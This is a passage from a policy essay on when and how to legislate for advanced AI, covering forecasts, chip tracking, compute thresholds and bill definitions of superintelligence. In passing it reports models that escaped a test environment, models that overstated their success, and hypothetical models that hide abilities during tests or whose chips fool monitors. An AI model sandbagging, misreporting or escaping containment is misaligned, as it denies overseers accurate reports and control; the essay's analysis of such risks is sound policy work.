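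The researcher Ege Erdil expects progress to be much slower than Cotra's extrapolation implies. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, a debate that Dwarkesh Patel published in November 2026, Erdil gave a median date of 2040 for full automation. That would give lawmakers at least three times as long as the EU AI Act took to write. But Erdil also gave about a 20% chance of an intelligence explosion that produces AI better than any human expert before 2029. A legislature that started work in December 2026 and took as long as California did would finish in November 2028. So even on this slower forecast, there is perhaps a one-in-five chance that lawmakers who put off starting will be late.

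### The record of forecasts

In October 2026 the writer Benjamin Todd scored eighteen months of AI forecasts in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. The general public and superforecasters (people with a strong record of predicting world events) underestimated progress the most. AI experts underestimated it by less, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Todd, who expected faster progress than most, had predicted that models would score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026, but they reached 94% by September.

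Forecasters have not always been so inaccurate. In a survey about AI progress during 2025, the median forecast for FrontierMath was 40% and the result 40.7%, according to Epoch AI. The largest error was on Cybench, a test of hacking skill, where the median forecast was 20 percentage points too low. A few months later, hacking was also the first area in which a model alarmed officials in Washington.

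People are also too sure of their forecasts, whatever they predict. Nicholas Carlini, a security researcher, asked readers to answer questions about AI with ranges they were 90% confident would contain the right answer. On a question about programming contests, the ranges were so narrow and scattered that at most half could be right. Carlini found the same overconfidence on every question.

Forecasts this unreliable shouldn't decide exactly when lawmakers start. If a law takes two years and forecasters expect a danger in four, lawmakers could wait two years before starting. But if the danger arrives in two years, any wait makes them late. If it arrives in eight, a law started now would be six years old when it was first needed, and might cover a kind of AI that nobody builds any more.

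The second mistake wastes money and may hold back useful products, but legislators would have six years to amend the law, whereas they might have no chance to correct the first. Todd's scoring suggests that people have recently been more likely to make the first mistake, though eighteen months of fast progress don't prove that progress will beat forecasts over the next eighteen too. The possibility of error in both directions is a reason to start early on powers and staff, which stay useful if the danger comes late, and to wait longer before writing technical detail, which goes out of date.

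### Whether a scare produces better law

Legislators move faster when they can see a danger. Senator Estes Kefauver began investigating the American drug industry in 1959, and by the middle of 1962 the resulting bill was in trouble. That July, newspapers reported that a government reviewer had blocked the sale of thalidomide in the United States. The drug had caused severe birth defects abroad. Congress passed a strengthened bill within three months. It required drugmakers to prove that their products worked. This requirement had little to do with thalidomide, but Kefauver's committee had spent years considering it.

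Congress moved even faster after the attacks of September 11, 2001, passing the Patriot Act in about six weeks. Legislators gave sixteen of its surveillance provisions an end date because they had so little time to consider them. In 2006 they made fourteen of those provisions permanent. An end date gives lawmakers a chance to reconsider a rushed law, but they can still keep most of it.

A scare mostly speeds up existing proposals, and their quality depends on the work people did beforehand. That favours drafting laws early, even if nobody expects to pass them soon. A scare also draws attention to the danger that caused it. After Mythos, officials understandably concentrated on software flaws, but that does little about automated research.

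In 2026 the executive branch responded to the alarm faster than Congress did. The Commerce Department restricted two Anthropic models in June, while Congress had passed no comparable law by December. Warning time also starts only when someone in government learns of the problem, which in the Australian Medicare case was three months after the breach.

Waiting to write rules is most dangerous if a threat gives no warning. A model that hides its abilities during tests, or one that a company uses only internally, might alarm nobody outside the company until it did serious harm.

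### Whether AI can speed up lawmaking

The AI systems that shorten lawmakers' warning could perhaps also help them respond faster. An AI system can compare a draft bill with thousands of existing statutes in an afternoon, sort public comments, and look for loopholes by playing a company that wants to evade the rule. It could also speed up testing. METR's standard evaluation involves about a thousand runs and should take about a day, but it usually takes one to two weeks because equipment fails and people have to check suspicious results. Better automation could plausibly remove some of that delay, which would help a regulator that had only Anthropic's 14-day wait to examine a model.

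Regulators most need help designing tests, because they don't yet know which ones would reveal a dangerous system. Current models are weakest at this, and METR's staff found no use for the tests that models designed. Owen and Bye had to check every result because the models overstated their success, and a ministry would have to check its AI adviser's work just as carefully. The ministry might also rely on a model made by a company it wanted to regulate, while such companies used equally good models to find loopholes in the bill and lobby against it.

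Amdahl's law also limits how much AI can speed up lawmaking, because some of the delay has nothing to do with drafting or analysis. If those tasks took up a quarter of California's 23 months (a share invented for illustration) and AI did them instantly, the law would still have taken 17 months. Much of the remaining time went to politics, since Newsom vetoed the first bill and Wiener had to build support for a second. After Newsom signed SB 53, it took another three months to take effect because California's constitution normally delays new laws until the following January. The EU gave companies a year to prepare for the duties on general-purpose models. Faster drafting also would not have brought the Soviet negotiators back to talks in 1984.

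Lawmakers can shorten some of these delays. California's constitution lets a law take effect immediately if two thirds of each house vote for it as an urgent measure. A legislature can also pass a general power in advance and let an agency fill in the detail when it is needed. The slowest step, winning a majority, then happens before the emergency. The agency still has to do the drafting and testing, where AI could save the most time.

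## Which options are lost by waiting

Even a sound law, passed quickly after plenty of warning, could come too late to work. A limit on who may train a dangerous model does little once thousands of people have downloaded one. While a legislature waits, companies go on selling chips, publishing research and releasing models, and no later law can reverse all of that.

Barnett's *The Closing Window* (August 2026) lists the options governments could lose by waiting. Barnett co-wrote the draft agreement by Scher and colleagues, but here considers whether governments could still impose a halt if they came to want one, and does not argue for an immediate halt.

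### What it means to keep the option

By Barnett's definition, governments keep the option if they could still impose sufficient restrictions after coming to believe that further frontier development posed unacceptable risks. By "sufficient", Barnett has in mind the demanding system in the draft agreement, which would cap training, monitor data centres, limit research and inspect rivals, but let people go on using existing models. Barnett accepts that a government content to rely on liability or company reports needs much less of this, so it has less to lose by waiting.

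The restrictions fall on training because use is far harder to control. A frontier model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips to train, but a copy can run on only a few. Deleting a dangerous model would not be a reliable fix either, because a government that deleted every copy could not prove it to a rival. The weights of the largest open models come to about a terabyte, which fits on a portable drive, and ordinary training scatters copies across many chips.

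Barnett also counts a model as catastrophically dangerous if it could substantially help build a directly harmful one, or if somebody could modify it to do so. The deadline could therefore come well before superintelligence, at the point where AI can automate much of AI research.

### Fifteen ways to lose it

Barnett describes fifteen pathways in four groups and rates how hard each would be to reverse.

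| | Almost impossible to reverse | Difficult | Reversible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware | | Governments lose track of existing chips; they lose track of new production | People learn to fool the monitoring |
| Training limits | Training methods keep improving; new kinds of AI need far less computation, or models gain abilities by running for longer | Developers train across many small clusters; research restrictions fail | |
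| Dangerous models | Someone develops one; someone releases one; someone releases one that can run and copy itself without human help | | |
| Politics | | Society comes to depend on AI; power spreads to more countries, or great powers fight | AI companies gain influence; states refuse inspections; nobody enforces the rules |

Nearly everything in the first column is information, such as a training method or a model's weights, and nobody can take information back once it spreads. Chips are easier to deal with because they are physical objects that wear out, though better training methods make old chips more useful.

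A published method cannot be made secret again, but a government that lacks support for a measure today can reasonably hope to find it later. Political support returned in 2026. *The Law of Stop* (2026) recounts that more than 1,200 people working at the leading AI companies called for an international way to pace automated AI development, shortly after OpenAI revealed that its models had broken out of a test environment. In September, the heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind endorsed Amodei's proposals on the day they appeared.

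### One chain from start to finish

Barnett also marks which pathways can directly cause others. One chain begins in a monitored data centre where, say, an engineer finds a way to make chips report harmless work while they train a forbidden model. Other governments stop trusting the monitors and demand either to see everything the chips run or to have them switched off. A major power finds this too intrusive and refuses inspections.

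Without inspections, nobody can confirm that this country has no secret research programme, so its rivals stop enforcing their own limits on research. Researchers go back to finding ways to train models with less computing power, until training a dangerous one no longer requires a large data centre. Somebody trains one on a cluster too small for anyone to monitor. Then the weights leak, or their owner publishes them, and anyone with a few chips can run the model.

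Barnett considers the first two problems in the chain reversible and the last three almost impossible to reverse. A reversible problem is therefore safe to leave only if somebody will fix it before it causes the next one.

Barnett gives no probabilities. If each of the five steps had a 50% chance of following from the one before (an invented figure), a successful deception would lead to the whole chain about 3% of the time. But Barnett's table lists eight pathways that can each lead directly to a dangerous model, including fooling the monitors, so blocking one chain would leave many others. The chain can also reinforce itself, because a model that automates AI research makes restrictions on human researchers far less effective.

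### Whether the first steps are cheap

Barnett recommends five steps that would keep the option open without halting development:

- tracking existing AI chips and limiting smuggling;
- keeping chip production in few places;
- developing ways to monitor what chips are doing;
- requiring developers to report capabilities, incidents and stockpiles of hardware;
- building enough trust between the United States and China for mutual inspection.

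Barnett says these measures would impose "relatively small costs today". Chip tracking is the easiest to check, because Congress has been considering it since May 2025 in the Chip Security Act. In one version, a server at a known location sends a signal to a chip and times the reply. No signal travels faster than light, so a quick reply shows that the chip is nearby.

The direct costs of chip location verification look small. The Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026) puts the government's share at $12 million over 2026–2031, mostly for ten extra staff. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* cites estimates of under $1 million for the software update and about $25,000 a year for each of 100 to 500 servers, or $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year for all of them.

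But the budget estimate leaves out most of what exporters would pay. Nobody is entitled to an export licence, so new conditions on one do not count as a mandate under federal budget law. An amendment that the House Rules Committee (2026) posted in June would require a separate analysis of the costs, which suggests that legislators did not think they knew them. Exporters worry more about losing trust. If foreign governments suspect that American chips can be used to spy on them, they may buy from Huawei instead.

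The bill is also weaker than Barnett's proposal because it would accept inspections or a company's own attestations in place of signals. Barnett wants tamper-resistant tracking that is always on, and chips that work only when their location is verified. A foreign buyer could fairly call that a kill switch, and Nvidia has promised that its chips do not contain one. The low estimates are for the bill's milder requirements.

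Chip tracking is more feasible than the industry has suggested. In March 2026, the Semiconductor Industry Association called the bill's mandates "potentially infeasible". Representative Bill Foster, a sponsor of the bill, has since said that Nvidia's staff privately told him they could track the chips (Newsroom America, *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts*, 2026). Nvidia did not confirm this, but it now plans to make tracking mandatory for certain foreign customers, as Radar Digital's *Jensen Huang testifies in Congress and Nvidia strengthens chip controls* reported on December 2. The next day, the chairman of the Senate Banking Committee signalled support for stricter chip bills (Political Wire, *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill*, 2026).

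Reporting duties and diplomacy also cost little, at least in money. Barnett's suggestion that governments limit small buyers' direct purchases of AI chips has a bigger downside, because those buyers would have to rent computing power, which could concentrate control of it further. *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration* notes that Amazon, Microsoft and Google already control over two thirds of the world's AI computing capacity.

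A more serious problem is that none of the five steps would slow anything in the first column of the table. Governments could take all five while researchers kept improving training methods and a company built a model that nobody could verifiably delete. The steps would preserve the option only if governments used it in time, and Barnett stresses that nobody knows where the points of no return are. Scher and colleagues proposed their low limits for the same reason, and Barnett's premises support those limits at least as well as they support stopping at the five steps.

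### What can wait for better advice

Superintelligent advisers might one day handle many problems better than people can, which is a reason to postpone those problems. William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, of the research organisation Forethought, examine this argument in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025). They expect that AI capable of doing research will compress a century of technological progress into a decade or less.

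They agree that some work can wait. If AI is about to transform the search for new medicines, searching by hand today helps only for the years until it does. Nanotechnology and ways of altering what people want will probably come late, so preparing for them now has limited value, though they would like a few people to develop expertise in these areas.

MacAskill and Moorhouse want people to start early on problems where the opportunity to act will close before advanced AI can give advice. Some of these opportunities involve setting precedents. Countries are now setting norms for autonomous weapons, which could affect how large their drone armies become. Major new agreements on outer space are likely by about 2027, and the last significant one has stood almost unchanged for nearly sixty years.

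Waiting can also rule out options that take a long time to prepare. Treaties and institutions take years to negotiate, and even superintelligent advisers might not speed that up much. People also need time to learn and think. At ten times the speed, the Cuban missile crisis would have lasted 31 hours. Robert Kennedy, who took part in the negotiations, thought a decision within 24 hours would have been quite different and much riskier.

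The distribution of power may also become fixed early. Somebody could use a moderately capable AI system to take over a government or an AI company, and would then control the superintelligence that came later, so nobody else could ask it to restore the balance of power. AI researchers can influence their employers today by refusing to work for reckless ones, but they will lose most of that influence once AI does their jobs.

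Because of this concern about power, MacAskill and Moorhouse want data centres and chip production spread across democratic countries, whereas Barnett wants production to stay concentrated. Barnett would at a minimum keep chipmaking equipment out of countries that are unlikely to accept inspections. A few factories in each of several cooperative democracies might therefore satisfy all three, though they would be harder to monitor than today's factories.

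A commenter on a forum post of *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* objected that the paper assumes people can control a superintelligence, which nobody has established. If they can't, they will have no trustworthy adviser to leave problems to. This objection weakens the case for deferring problems more than the case for starting early. It also suggests that preventing a loss of control should come well before asteroid mining.

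### Agreeing before anyone knows who will win

MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that some agreements are possible only while nobody knows who will build superintelligence first. The United States and China, for example, could each promise to respect the other's sovereignty and share the benefits if it gets there first. A country might well prefer a guaranteed 20% of future power and resources to a 20% chance of all of it. Once a country had built superintelligence first, it would no longer have a reason to make the promise.

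Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026) gives an example in which two powers each control 10 units of resources. Without a deal, one will end up with 10,000 units and the other with 1. Suppose each power values every tenfold increase equally. Going from 1 to 10,000 takes four such increases, so an even chance of winning is worth the same as two increases from 1, or a guaranteed 100 units. Splitting the total equally would give each power 5,000.

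On the same assumptions, the gain from a deal shrinks as the winner becomes clearer:

| Chance that the US wins | Least the US would accept | Least China would accept | Left to share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 100 | 100 | 9,800 |
| 80% | about 1,600 | about 6 | about 8,400 |
| 90% | about 4,000 | about 3 | about 6,000 |
| 99% | about 9,100 | about 1 | about 900 |

Some deal still beats the gamble when the stronger side has a 99% chance of winning, but that side would refuse an equal split once its chance passed about 92%. The two governments don't have to agree on the odds to reach a deal. One would still be possible if each were 90% sure that it would win, since they would want about 8,000 units in total, but not if each were 95% sure, since they would then want more than 12,000.

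The example depends heavily on how much the powers dislike risk. A government that cared only about its average result would value the even gamble at about 5,000 units, so an equal split would be no better for it. One that mainly wanted to outrank its rival might prefer to gamble.

Enforcement is harder still, because a country confident of taking everything has a strong reason to break the deal and would no longer fear sanctions or a bad reputation. A commenter on Forethought's *Should we make grand deals about post-AGI outcomes?* points out that powerful parties have often broken earlier agreements. Forethought suggests the two sides could grow in step, each watching the other and able to retaliate, so that neither could win in a single move. It cites the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972, which limited defences so that both superpowers stayed vulnerable. But the United States withdrew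 from the treaty in 2002, a decade after the Soviet Union collapsed.

AI systems might enforce an agreement against the country that built them, but *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) explains why this would be difficult. The country would have to guarantee that its AI would not help it mistreat others or build a successor that would. Each generation of AI would have to pass this guarantee on to the next, and developers cannot yet reliably steer even one generation. If they learned to steer many, somebody could use the same method to make malicious or badly chosen principles permanent.

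### Early rules that outlast their reasons

Early rules can also close off options. Congress began regulating airline routes and fares in 1938, when the industry was young. From 1950 to 1974, the Civil Aeronautics Board, which enforced the controls, received 79 applications from companies that wanted to enter the scheduled domestic market and approved none. Congress didn't vote to end the controls until 1978. Its decision was helped by evidence from airlines that flew within a single state, which the board didn't regulate and which charged much less. A department that licensed every developer of advanced AI would have similar power over newcomers, and there might be no unregulated developers to compare with.

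Nuclear law is a closer parallel, because legislators were responding to a new and catastrophic danger. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 gave the US government ownership of all fissile material and made information about nuclear weapons secret from the moment it existed, whoever produced it. In 1954, Congress let private companies build and run reactors, but the secrecy rule still applies after eighty years. Keeping bomb designs secret may well be right, but we would also expect this outcome if companies had the influence to loosen the monopoly and no similarly influential group wanted to challenge the secrecy.

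Small procedural rules can also matter. MacAskill and Moorhouse note that American regulators held a key meeting on the first Covid vaccine almost a month after the trial results, possibly because they had to announce such meetings at least 15 days ahead. The Outer Space Treaty's long life is as good a reason to keep bad clauses out of the next treaty as it is to take part in negotiating it.

Some early schemes are easy to drop. In the 1990s the Clinton administration promoted the Clipper chip, which would have let officials listen to encrypted phone calls. A researcher found a serious flaw in 1994, and only one commercial phone ever used the chip, according to the Center for Cybersecurity Policy & Law's *Congress Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities*. The government could drop the chip because hardly anyone had adopted it. Barnett's tracking would have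 to be in every new AI chip and resist tampering, so a flaw or government misuse would be much harder to deal with.

On Barnett's scale, the airline controls were difficult to reverse but not almost impossible. Travellers waited forty years for cheaper flights, but Congress did eventually act, whereas nobody can recall published weights. That difference favours early restraint as long as someone outside the system keeps enough power to change it. Power is still fairly spread out today. 80,000 Hours' *Extreme power concentration* notes that no country earns more than a quarter of the world's income and no company as much as 1%. An early rule that let one government or company control all advanced AI could remove the people who would otherwise repeal it, making the rule about as permanent as a leaked model.

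### A test for a single decision

Both kinds of loss depend on the particular measure, so it makes sense to sort decisions one at a time:

1. What could happen during the wait that nobody could easily reverse? The answer should be a specific event, such as a release of weights, a treaty conference or one country pulling ahead.
2. Would acting now prevent that event or limit the damage?
3. If the early measure turned out to be wrong, who could undo it, and would they want to?

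If no event would close off the option, or acting now would not help, the decision can wait while governments prepare. If acting would help and a later legislature could easily repeal the measure, it is worth acting on fairly thin evidence. The choice is hard when both waiting and acting are difficult to reverse, and the best option is then usually the smallest measure that would still prevent the loss.

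| Decision | What waiting could lose | If the early measure is wrong | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fix the safety test that a superintelligence must pass | Little, since nobody knows the right test | Companies may build their safety work around it | Wait, and pay for research on tests |
| Make developers report capabilities and incidents | Evidence from models that still misbehave openly | A legislature can amend the duty | Act now |
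| Track new AI chips | Knowledge of where the chips sold meanwhile have gone | Software can change, but lost customers may not return | Act now, starting with software |
| Ban the release of weights that testers find catastrophically dangerous | Control of any such model, permanently | A legislature can lift the ban, though open projects may have closed | Act now, and keep the ban narrow |
| Create an agency to license all advanced AI | Years of lead time | The agency and its licence holders may resist repeal | Hire staff and draft powers now, and delay general licensing |
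| Agree with China on sharing the gains | The period when neither side knows who will win | Each side could hold the other to bad terms | Start talks now, and sign limited terms that expire |

People who disagree about AI will fill in the second column differently. Someone who expects superintelligence to be decades away would leave much of it blank and could reasonably put off everything except the reporting duty and perhaps the rules on chips.

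## Whether rules written early can identify the right systems

A law passed in time can still apply to the wrong systems. Legislators who write rules early have to describe technology they haven't seen. Critics expect them to describe it badly, and their best example is the EU AI Act.

### What the EU's first draft missed

The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, nineteen months before OpenAI released ChatGPT. The draft classified AI systems mostly by their intended purpose. It banned a few uses, such as social scoring by public authorities, and listed others as "high-risk", including ranking job applicants and assessing people's creditworthiness. Companies that built high-risk systems would have to manage the risks, keep records and make sure people could oversee the results. Most other companies would have few duties or none.

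This approach works poorly for a model with no particular purpose, which can write poems, screen job applicants and find security flaws. Under the draft, a small company that turned such a model into a hiring tool would have had to meet all the duties for hiring tools, even though only the model's developer knew how it had been trained. The list also left out dangers that came from the model itself, such as skill at hacking.

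Fixing this took more than two years. In November 2021 Slovenia, which then chaired the council of EU governments, proposed a text that would have exempted most developers of general-purpose AI. The council's agreed position of December 2022 instead extended some of the high-risk duties to them. In June 2023 the European Parliament voted for separate duties on "foundation models". That November, France, Germany and Italy objected and wanted companies to regulate themselves through codes of conduct. The December 2023 deal kept binding duties. Developers of general-purpose models must document their models, and if a model poses "systemic risk" they must also test it, reduce the risks and report serious incidents. The EU's AI Act presumes systemic risk if training took more than 10^25 operations.

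The 2021 draft got a good deal right. Most of its high-risk uses are in the final law, since people could see that an unfair hiring tool might cause harm without foreseeing ChatGPT. But the draft failed on the most capable models because it was based on the assumption that every system has a purpose, and a longer list of purposes would not have helped. A short, general duty to control serious risks from any AI system would probably have stayed useful for longer. The EU was also lucky to be slow, because if it had passed the Act within a year, it would have had to amend a law already in force.

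The detailed part of the Act has been harder to put into practice too. Companies need technical standards to show that a high-risk system complies, and the bodies writing those standards fell behind. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing the high-risk duties, due in August 2026, to as late as December 2027, or August 2028 for AI built into products such as medical devices. The duties on general-purpose models, which negotiators added last and worded more generally, had started on schedule three months earlier. (They also apply to far fewer companies, so this is not quite a fair race.)

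### Why compute thresholds age

The European threshold of 10^25 floating-point operations was roughly the amount of computation used to train GPT-4, the leading model when negotiators chose the threshold. By June 2025, Epoch AI had counted more than thirty models trained at that scale, several of them well behind the frontier. As companies spend more on training, a fixed threshold covers a growing number of ordinary models.

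A compute threshold can also start to miss dangerous systems as training methods improve. Scher and colleagues assumed that the computation needed for a given capability falls threefold each year, the low end of the estimates Barnett cites, which go up to sixtyfold. The table applies three rates to a capability that takes 10^26 operations today.

| Yearly fall in computation needed | Needed after one year | Needed after three years | Time until it drops below 10^25 |
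|---|---|---|---|
| Threefold | 3.3 × 10^25 | 3.7 × 10^24 | 25 months |
| Tenfold | 10^25 | 10^23 | 12 months |
| Sixtyfold | 1.7 × 10^24 | 4.6 × 10^20 | 7 months |

The last row is hard to believe over three years, because it would mean training today's most advanced kind of model with less computation than GPT-2 is usually estimated to have used in 2019. But even at the slowest rate, if a law came into force two years after its drafters chose a threshold of 10^26, it would miss models with the capability they had in mind unless those models used nine times as much computation as they needed.

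Computation was never a very good guide to capability. Before Ball joined the White House, he and the legal scholar Ketan Ramakrishnan pointed out in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025) that no research had found models above 10^26 operations to be especially likely to cause a catastrophe. Josh You, an analyst at Epoch AI, believes OpenAI thought GPT-4.5, a very large model it released in early 2025, was worse at coding than Anthropic's smaller Claude 3.6 Sonnet (Transformer, *Where have the really big AI models gone?*). Anthropic's next model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, was one of the best available at the time, but Anthropic told the academic Ethan Mollick that it would not count as a 10^26 model and had cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train (Simon Willison's Weblog). Its computation and its cost were both too low for SB 1047 to have covered it.

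### Computation spent when a model runs

OpenAI's o1 models, released the month Newsom vetoed SB 1047, weakened the link further. They rely on reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model tries tasks and is rewarded for success, and the same model does better on many tasks with longer to think. Ball and Ramakrishnan think o1-mini, the small version, would almost certainly have fallen outside the bill, although it could beat many leading models at coding and mathematics.

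Reasoning takes little computation compared with training. Running a model takes about two operations per active parameter for each token (a word or fragment of a word) it produces. Suppose a model has 200 billion active parameters and spends a billion tokens on one hard problem. That takes 4 × 10^20 operations, so its owner could do it 250,000 times with the computation used in one training run of 10^26 operations. A threshold based on training computation doesn't count any of this use. Caputo (2025) observed in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* that governments around the world were writing or revising laws on the assumption that larger training runs would produce more advanced AI, just as companies were turning to reasoning instead.

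Barnett notes that this problem may be limited, because a model that becomes dangerous only by running for a very long time on a task may need a cluster of chips so large that a government would already be monitoring it. A law that counts only the computation used in training would still need to be amended to make use of that monitoring.

Even counting the training computation is harder than it looks. Ball and Ramakrishnan list questions that a statute would have to answer:

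- If one model writes the training data for another, does the computation it uses count?
- If a run fails and engineers restart it from an earlier point, do they count the lost work?
- If a model goes on learning after release, does everything it does count as training?
- If a covered model invents a more efficient design, does the law also cover small models built with that design?

Each question has several reasonable answers, and companies would prefer the ones that kept them just below the threshold. States might also choose different answers, so a model could be covered in one state and exempt in a neighbouring one. The fourth question matters most for superintelligence, because a company that had automated its research might produce a much better model with much less computation. The threshold would then miss the kind of model legislators most needed to cover.

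### The threshold as a first filter

Supporters of compute thresholds know most of this. Backers of SB 1047 mostly defended its compute threshold as a rough proxy, meant to catch the generation of models after GPT-4. Laws often rely on proxies, such as a minimum driving age. Developers can also estimate how much computation a model will use before training starts, which they can't do with the results of any capability test.

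How much the errors matter depends on what happens to a model after it crosses the threshold. A crude threshold can be acceptable if someone examines the models that cross it. In Europe, the developer of a harmless model that exceeds 10^25 operations has to complete some paperwork, but can argue that the model does not pose systemic risk. The same model would be illegal under the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues.

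Later examination cannot catch a dangerous model that the filter missed. The AI Act deals with this by letting the Commission designate a model below the threshold as a systemic risk, on grounds such as its performance in tests or its number of users. That helps only if officials notice the model, and they might not if a company used it only internally. So a legislature that treats a threshold as a filter should set it low, attach light duties to it, and provide some way to update it.

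Some people would write the dangerous property itself, such as a strong tendency to deceive, into the law instead of a proxy for it. Ball and Ramakrishnan object that this would give developers a reason not to look for the property, much like the pressure Karnofsky described at Anthropic. They also note that such properties are likely to emerge during training, when they are hardest to measure.

### Regulating companies by what they spend

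Ball and Ramakrishnan would apply the law to companies instead of models. Their sample text covers anyone who spent more than $1 billion on advanced AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. It defines that research as work aimed at producing models that can reason across many domains at a level "comparable to or surpassing that of typical human cognition". They offer the figure as an illustration and leave open what a covered company would have to do.

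Ball and Ramakrishnan think AI developers are more like banks than drugmakers. Something a drugmaker does after a medicine leaves the factory rarely makes that medicine more dangerous, so regulators can approve each medicine separately. A bank can quickly make a safe product risky by running itself badly, so regulators supervise the whole firm. Similarly, a widely used AI model may become unsafe from one day to the next because somebody finds a new way to trick it or the developer stops watching for misuse.

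Supervising a company also covers dangers that don't come from any single model. Thieves might steal a secret training method, or a disloyal employee might sabotage the safety systems. A company might run a hundred small models together, none of them over a threshold, and get something as dangerous as one large model. It might also use a model internally to trade on financial markets, where much of the risk would depend on the people and other software involved. A company-wide duty could also cover the internal use that Mowshowitz thought Anthropic's June framework neglected.

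Legislators can also track companies more easily than models, because the list of companies that spend billions on AI changes slowly and anyone can follow it without understanding how the models work. Rules that apply only to these companies exempt startups and let a regulator with few technical staff concentrate on five or ten firms.

But a spending trigger also becomes outdated. If the computation needed for a capability falls by two-thirds each year, and costs fall in step, a system that takes $1 billion to develop today will take about $37 million in three years. The trigger would still cover the leading companies, because they would keep spending, but it would miss a follower that reproduced their work cheaply or a group that stole or downloaded a model. It is therefore better suited to the first superintelligence, which will probably come from one of the biggest spenders, than to later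 copies. It also cannot support a ban, which has to apply even to people who have spent nothing.

Some measures, including California's SB 53 and Anthropic's proposed framework, combine a compute threshold with a test of the company's size. Requiring both catches fewer ordinary developers by mistake, but it also misses more dangerous models, because the law doesn't apply to a model that meets only one of the criteria.

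### Two definitions of superintelligence

Two American bills go further and define superintelligence itself. Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, S. 2938, in September 2025. It has not left committee, according to LegisLetter's summary, *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*. The Sanders–Casar bill followed a year later. Its official summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, describes the bill's definition more loosely than some accounts, which use the phrase "most domains."

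| | Hawley–Blumenthal | Sanders–Casar |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison with people | Matches or exceeds human cognitive performance across most domains | Matches or exceeds it across a broad range of domains or tasks, or could with easy modification |
| Other conditions | Must also be able to work autonomously for long periods in open-ended settings, and potentially to modify itself to escape human control | None |
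| Another way to qualify | None | Able to plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity |
| What the definition does | Directs the Department of Energy to study such systems | Makes building one a crime |

The wording of the Sanders–Casar definition leaves much room for interpretation. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, Astra scored 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath and 100% on ExploitBench, a hacking test. Hardly any human could match either score. If "a broad range" means mathematics, programming, hacking and a good deal of professional work, a prosecutor could make a strong case that the definition already covers Astra.

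OpenAI's lawyers would probably begin by disputing what "human" means. Astra is far better at mathematics than the average person, but the bill's summary does not specify whether the comparison is with an average person, a professional or the best in the world. The lawyers could then point to tasks that current models do badly, such as designing useful tests of AI. The prosecutor would answer that a broad range of tasks does not have to include every task, or even most of them.

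The two sides would also disagree about the evidence. ARC-AGI-3 tests whether a model can explore unfamiliar environments, work out their rules, identify a goal and plan how to reach it. OpenAI reports that Astra scored 99.9% and calls this effectively human-level on that benchmark. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports a score of 62.7% in the organisation's standard setup, in which the model carries forward only the notes it chooses to keep. ARC Prize also has a setup that preserves more of a model's reasoning between steps. A court would have to decide which conditions count. The phrase "easily be modified" makes that harder, because better software around a model might count as an easy modification.

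The Sanders–Casar bill's other criterion is whether a system could disempower humanity. This avoids comparisons with people, but nobody can safely test it. The summary gives "undermining the U.S. government" as an example of disempowerment. A broad reading could include breaking into a federal agency's computers, a serious crime that falls short of ending human control.

Astra would more easily escape the Hawley–Blumenthal definition, because a system has to meet every condition. It can finish software tasks that take a person about a work week, but lawyers could dispute whether that is a "long period", and software tasks with a clear goal are not very open-ended. "Potentially" modifying itself could mean anything from writing good training code to stealing its own weights and retraining them in secret. Summaries of the bill also differ on its main test. LegisLetter uses "match or exceed",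 while the tracking site CongressDocket uses "superhuman", which would exclude a system that only equals people.

The vagueness does less damage in the Hawley–Blumenthal bill, because officials would use the definition of superintelligence only to know what to look out for, and nobody's liberty would depend on whether a system met it. Developers would have to submit a model for testing if it took more than 10^26 operations to train, and would face fines of at least $1 million a day if they refused.

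Naming tests and pass marks would make the definition in the Sanders–Casar bill more precise, but both would quickly become outdated. For example, models had scored above 90% on FrontierMath by September, far sooner than Todd expected. It might be better to let an agency name the covered systems in advance, so that a developer would know whether its system was covered before risking prison.

### Perplexity as a yardstick

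In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested measuring AI progress by perplexity, as part of the company's wider proposal for shared limits. Perplexity is a number for how badly a model predicts text it has not seen before. For a text of N tokens,

perplexity = exp(−(1/N) × Σ ln pᵢ)

where pᵢ is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. Suppose a text has three tokens, and a model gives them probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8. The perplexity is 4, which means that on average the model was as unsure as if it had been choosing among four equally likely tokens. A better model that gave each token a probability of 1/2 would have a perplexity of 2. Researchers usually report the natural logarithm of perplexity, called the loss, which is 1.39 for the first model and 0.69 for the second.

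OpenAI measures its models on its internal source code (KIberblick, *OpenAI will KI-Tempo an der Perplexity messen*, 2026). Faisal (2026) reports in *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants a Speed Limit on AI* that GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99, GPT-4 about 0.91, and more recent models below 0.8. Pachocki expects further "transformative capabilities" at a loss of about 0.68 to 0.7, but doesn't know what they will be.

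Pachocki (*Perplexity and Intelligence*, 2026) argues that most techniques in modern AI only harness an intelligence that comes from learning to predict, or equivalently compress, a huge amount of data. If that is right, better prediction should be detectable before anyone knows which new abilities it will bring. A prediction score also stays useful longer than a benchmark on which models can reach the maximum score, as Astra has on several.

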